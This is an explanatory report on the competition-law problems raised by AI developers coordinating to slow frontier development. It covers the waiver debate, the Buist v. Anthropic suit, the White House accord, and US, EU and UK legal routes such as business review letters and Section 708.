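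An AI standards body would face the same temptations. If five large developers wrote a test that a model could pass only if its maker employed fifty safety specialists, a small developer with ten specialists would fail even if its model were safer. The large developers could defend the test more easily if outsiders had helped write it, small companies had a vote, and a maker could appeal by showing that it had reached the same level of safety in another way.

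### Carmakers and cleaner exhaust

The car industry shows what can go wrong when competitors cooperate on a safety technology. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers had shared patents with each other free of charge, and the government said they had also agreed that none would install new equipment before the others. Under such an agreement, a company would gain little from inventing a better device because it couldn't be the first to install it.

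According to the complaint, the companies planned to tell California that they could not fit certain exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. After the state approved devices made by independent firms, the carmakers fitted the controls for the 1966 model year. The case ended that October with a consent decree, a court-approved settlement. The companies admitted nothing but promised not to restrain each other's work on pollution controls.

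The European Commission's 2021 decision about exhaust-cleaning fluid, discussed earlier, involved similar conduct. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on an agreement to limit technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as standardizing the filler neck for the fluid tank and discussing the quality of the fluid.

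In both cases the companies agreed to do less for public health than they could have. The comparison is unfair to AI developers in one respect, because a pause in development would be meant to do more for public safety. But the form of the agreement would be similar, since competitors would again be promising not to get ahead of each other. The comparison also shows a risk of broad pauses, because developers who stopped publishing or building everything related to a dangerous model might also stop competing to make it safe.

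The government's motives can also be suspect. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they reached a deal with California to make cleaner cars than the Trump administration wanted to require. It closed the investigation in February 2020 without bringing a case.

### The waiver debate

By the summer of 2026, several developers were publicly discussing a slowdown. Felstead reports that Anthropic said in June it would expect to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to give AI companies some antitrust protection when they work together on security risks.

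On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company and that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments would then seek a global arrangement. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was legally difficult. He wanted the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

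A waiver for conversations between companies would not necessarily cover any agreement that results. Discussing how to measure a dangerous capability carries little competition risk, but the risk is among the highest when companies promise not to release any model that has it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the proposal but said two days later that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Lehane expected no waiver to be needed. He pointed out that airlines may share sensitive information for safety and that the Obama administration had approved sharing information about cyberattacks.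 Those are good precedents for sharing incident reports but have little bearing on agreements to slow AI development.

That same day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The worry is that regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones stop competing with each other. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, though his agency was already investigating the company over risks to consumers.

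Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, was blunter, calling the plan "a cartel by another name". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said he did not want to prejudge the question. The administration's view later seemed to harden, judging by the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

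Congress was divided too. Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill, according to a mid-September report (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of Section 1. They say a slowdown gives them less for their money, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

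The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding together whether to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. The complaint also does not claim that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer, the favorable replies from Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as acceptance, and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. It also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, about the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

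The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. Both statements have innocent explanations. Amodei may have asked for a waiver because he thought the plan might be illegal and didn't want to carry it out without permission. Altman may have meant only cooperation that is already lawful.

An agreement made in public can still be illegal. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington let passengers pursue a claim that large airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats, partly through public talk about "capacity discipline". But under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Executives at rival developers who say that slower progress would be good may only share an opinion. A timetable,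 a list of delayed models or a penalty for leaving would be much stronger evidence of an agreement.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. If every company kept releasing models as fast as before, there would be little to compensate. If they did slow down, the sums could be large. Suppose 20 million subscribers each received a service worth $10 a year less than it would otherwise have been:

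20 million × $10 = $200 million

tripled under the Clayton Act: $600 million

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. That is a concern about product risk, and the plaintiffs do not have to prove it. Under the rivals question, the lawsuit is still a competition case because the alleged harm would end if the companies acted independently.

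The lawsuit was less than three months old in early December 2026. Federal courts often take longer than that to decide whether a complaint should proceed, so the allegations were probably still untested.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, announced that leading AI executives had signed a voluntary agreement on safety standards, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Johnson called it a statement of principles and Trump called it "morally binding". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said it would involve internal risk reviews and outside auditors. Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his plan for evaluators inside companies.

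A voluntary accord does not give companies antitrust immunity, even if a president approves it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus gasoline to keep its price from falling, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court said that officials who "winked at" the plan could not make it legal, because Congress had set up a different procedure for granting immunity and the companies had not used it.

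Internal reviews and outside audits need little protection from competition law, since each company can carry them out on its own. Trump's remark that the companies would be "policing each other" is more worrying. If several developers jointly cut off a smaller one for failing an audit, the smaller developer could sue them for an unlawful boycott. They might say the White House had encouraged them, but it would be safer to report the failure to an authority and let each company decide alone whether to keep dealing with the developer.

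### Exemption, guidance or regulation

The argument for an exemption is that cautious lawyers prevent useful cooperation long before a court would review it. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say in private that antitrust worries are a central reason the companies don't work together more. The ICLE, a research center on law and economics, adds that this harm is easy to miss because it consists of projects that never start. The harm is also hard to measure, and a company that doesn't want to share its research has an incentive to cite legal advice as the reason.

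In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers on whether cooperation to slow AI needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because an agency can change it more easily than Congress can fix a bad statute. At least one thought explicit coordination did need an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope. The Chamber, a business group, chose the experts and did not say who gave which answer, so these are informed opinions rather than a survey of the profession.

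Any new guidance would have to replace the joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew in December 2024. Those guidelines included "safety zones", in which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) calls them an excellent way to reduce legal costs, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wants new guidance specifically on AI safety.

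Bringing the old zones back would not help the largest developers. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20 percent, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 77 percent in the estimate of business use cited earlier. The research zone required at least three other independent efforts that could replace the joint one, which would be difficult to meet if every leading developer took part. To cover these developers, new guidelines would need a zone defined by what companies do, such as exchanging reports of attacks, rather than by their size.

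Some lawyers think the present law is good enough. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. This is convincing for testing and incident reports, but much less so for a pause in development.

The remaining critics want the government to make the decision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The leading company has the most to gain if everyone keeps their places. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and discuss how to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants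 Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout complains that the companies want immunity from collusion law, a special regulator and freedom from state laws.

Amodei himself moved towards legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlined a law with risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development. If Congress imposed those limits, developers could obey them without agreeing on anything among themselves, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The objection that safety rules favor large companies would remain, and the bill would still be hard to get through Congress.

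### Legal routes in the United States

| Route | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | Says whether the department presently intends to sue over a planned project | Does not bind private plaintiffs or states, and the department can change its mind |
| FTC advisory opinion | Gives the FTC's view of a planned project | Does not bind private plaintiffs or states, and the FTC can withdraw it |
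| Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantees the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses | Excludes agreements to restrict sales or divide markets |
| Agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Gives companies a defense to antitrust claims | The government must approve and supervise the agreement |
| New exemption | Can stop private lawsuits as well as government ones | Congress must pass it, and a loose wording could protect a cartel |
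| Law that requires a pause | Removes the need for an agreement | Congress must decide when and how developers pause |

The business review letter is the easiest option to try. In July 2020 the Justice Department used one to clear a plan by six drug companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments for COVID-19. The companies promised not to exchange prices. AI developers could describe a joint testing program in similar detail. Felstead suspects that they have not done so because the department might decline to say what it would do, which would leave them more worried than before. A favorable letter would not have prevented *Buist*, since private subscribers brought that case.

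The research act fits joint testing well because it covers experiments, the testing of models and the exchange of research information. Companies that notify the government in time can limit their liability to actual damages, which would reduce the $600 million in the example above to $200 million. But the act would probably not cover a pause, because it excludes restrictions on marketing and distribution. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are short, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

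An exemption could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about threats and help each other stop them. Congress gave that law an expiry date and has since extended it only for short periods, so it may no longer be in force. The Law Reform Institute, a think tank, has drafted a version for the risks of frontier models. It would protect exchanges of "information or assistance", and Felstead sees considerable merit in it. On its face, that wording does not cover a promise to withhold a product. Such a law could therefore settle the lawyers' doubts about incident reports without resolving the argument about a slowdown.

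Section 708 comes closest to Amodei's idea of government-mediated talks. It lets the president bring companies together to make voluntary agreements for national defense. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose, and officials attend the meetings and keep records. This oversight would make secret deals harder, but the administration would also have considerable influence over which companies took part.

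### European and British rules

A US waiver would not protect a developer in Europe. Article 101 expressly mentions agreements that limit "technical development", so regulators would have an obvious basis for challenging a joint slowdown. The developers could claim the exemption described at the start, but they would have to show that the agreement produced real benefits, that consumers received a fair share of them, that every restriction was indispensable and that some competition remained.

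The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are more permissive toward standards. A standard is normally lawful if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody is forced to follow it and everyone can use it on fair terms. A separate regulation exempts many joint research projects, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent. The exemption does not cover agreements that limit output or stop the partners from doing their own research. Companies with a novel question can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter.

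EU courts have sometimes been more open than American ones to arguments about the public interest. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule protected lawyers' independence, even though it limited competition. In a 2023 case about football's European Super League, the court clarified that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. A shared testing rule might be allowed under *Wouters*, but a plain agreement to stop releasing models probably would not be.

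Britain's CMA has similar guidelines and a more generous policy on environmental sustainability. Since October 2023, companies planning an agreement in this area have been able to discuss it informally with the CMA, which does not expect to fine those that follow its advice in good faith. When it assesses agreements to fight climate change, it also counts benefits to everyone in Britain, not only the customers who pay more. The policy does not cover AI safety agreements, though they raise the same difficulty, because most of the people a safer model protects may never buy it.

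British ministers also have a power close to the waiver Amodei wanted. Under the Competition Act 1998, they can exclude an agreement from the ban on cartels for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They did so in March 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. The order listed what the supermarkets could discuss and did not allow them to share information about costs or prices.
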